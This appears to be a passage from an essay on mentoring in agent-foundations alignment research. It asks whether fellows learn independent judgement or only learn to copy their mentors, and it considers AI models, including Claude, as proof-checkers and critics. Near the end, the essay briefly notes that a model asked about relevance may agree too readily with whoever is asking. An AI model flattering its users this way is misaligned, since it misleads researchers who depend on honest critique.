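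One commenter on Wentworth's post worried that newcomers would inherit mistakes from experienced researchers. If an experienced researcher says that an idea won't work because of Y, progress may depend on somebody noticing that Y is wrong, and a newcomer who is used to hearing such verdicts in person may be less likely to notice than one who reads them in a paper. Another commenter complained that nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why rewarding an AI for making people smile is certain to fail rather than just likely to. Wentworth answered that nobody will prove such things either way in a field this young, and that most people should ignore ideas that look unlikely to work while one or two keep looking into them. That division of work is sensible if experienced researchers are roughly right about which ideas are unlikely to work, but the commenters were asking how anyone would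 know whether they are.

An accuracy test sounds like the obvious way to settle this, but a simple one would mislead. Suppose someone collects 100 old research ideas whose value has since become clear, and the mentor judges 70 of them correctly. A fellow who guesses gets about 50 right. The fellow then learns to give the same verdict as the mentor 90% of the time, and does so equally often whether the mentor is right or wrong:

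0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66

The fellow has improved from 50 to 66 just by copying the mentor. The 30 ideas that the mentor misjudged help distinguish copying from independent judgement. The copying fellow gets only three of those right, and a fellow with independent judgement should get many more.

Finding 100 such ideas in agent foundations would be hard. Some have been settled, such as Scott Garrabrant's two refuted conjectures from 2015, but proofs and counterexamples mostly test judgements of correctness. A better sign of relevance may be whether people who don't share the mentor's views find the work useful. Kwa suggested something like this in the dialogue. After reading the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, he concluded that paradigms are just approaches that catch on because they solve many people's problems, including those of people who started with different approaches.

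*Risks from Learned Optimization* passes Kwa's test better than anything else from these programs, since researchers with very different expectations about AI use its concept of inner alignment. But Hubinger disagreed with many people at MIRI about which kind of AI to study, so the paper is weak evidence that he inherited their judgement. It fits the finding that protégés do best on topics of their own.

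Soares's method has some support from elsewhere. Lawrence Chan told Kwa that people at CHAI, an AI safety center in Berkeley, had done something similar when they worked on inferring goals from behavior. Impossibility theorems seemed to rule this out, yet people can get a good idea of what someone wants by watching them. The researchers resolved this tension fairly quickly and went on to ordinary theory and experiments, a stage that Kwa says his own team never reached. Kwa thinks this validates the basic idea, although he also thinks the line of research didn't go anywhere.

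Fellows probably learned both research skills and how to predict their mentors' judgements. Making a vague idea concrete enough to fail is a skill that Gillen and Barnett could use without asking Soares. It is not yet clear whether fellows learned to judge relevance themselves or to predict what their mentors would say. If theorists mature as slowly as the scientists in Ma and colleagues' data, the effects of Soares's mentoring may not be clear until about 2033.

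### AI as a source of feedback

A newcomer in late 2026 can get feedback that the earlier fellows could not. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

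About two years earlier, Altair had tried to hire contractors to write two much simpler proofs in Lean, one of the Good Regulator Theorem and one of the internal model principle. Many people were interested, but according to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the work soon seemed likely to cost far more than it was worth. Now that AI can write such proofs, fellows depend much less on a mentor to find their mistakes.

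The Good Regulator Theorem also shows that people still have to do some of the checking. Lean could confirm that the theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to notice how little its definition of a model requires. A fellow who has a definition but no claim, like many of Wentworth's fellows, has nothing for Lean to check.

Theorists have noticed the difference in their own work. Besides Demski's remark about a tipping point, AFFINE's organizers report that Fable, a newer Claude model, is much better than the earlier Opus 4.8 for research in technical mathematics. Both remarks are about getting more work done, and neither is about whether AI is a good critic or can tell a theorist which project to drop.

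The organizers expect finding the right question to remain the bottleneck, and a simple calculation supports this in the short run. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two to choose the question and eight to prove something about it. If AI makes the proof work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, and choosing the question takes 71% of that time instead of 20%. The mentor would then have three or four results to judge in the time one used to take.

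This may not last. Some judgements of relevance need only wide reading. An AI that knows the literature might have made Shlegeris's main criticism of Soares's team in the first week. AI agents can also test whether a theorem's assumptions hold in trained networks, so experiments could answer part of the question of relevance.

A fellow could now ask an AI every working day whether a project is relevant, and get 60 answers in 12 weeks. As with a mentor, repetition would remove the random error but not the bias. A language model's training data on agent foundations comes largely from papers and posts by the same small group of researchers, so the model may reproduce their opinions, just as a fellow might. It may also agree too readily with whoever is asking.

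The test with 100 old ideas would take much less effort to run on an AI than on a fellow, but the AI's training data may include how those ideas turned out. A fair test would need untried ideas, and someone would then have to try them to learn which verdicts were right.
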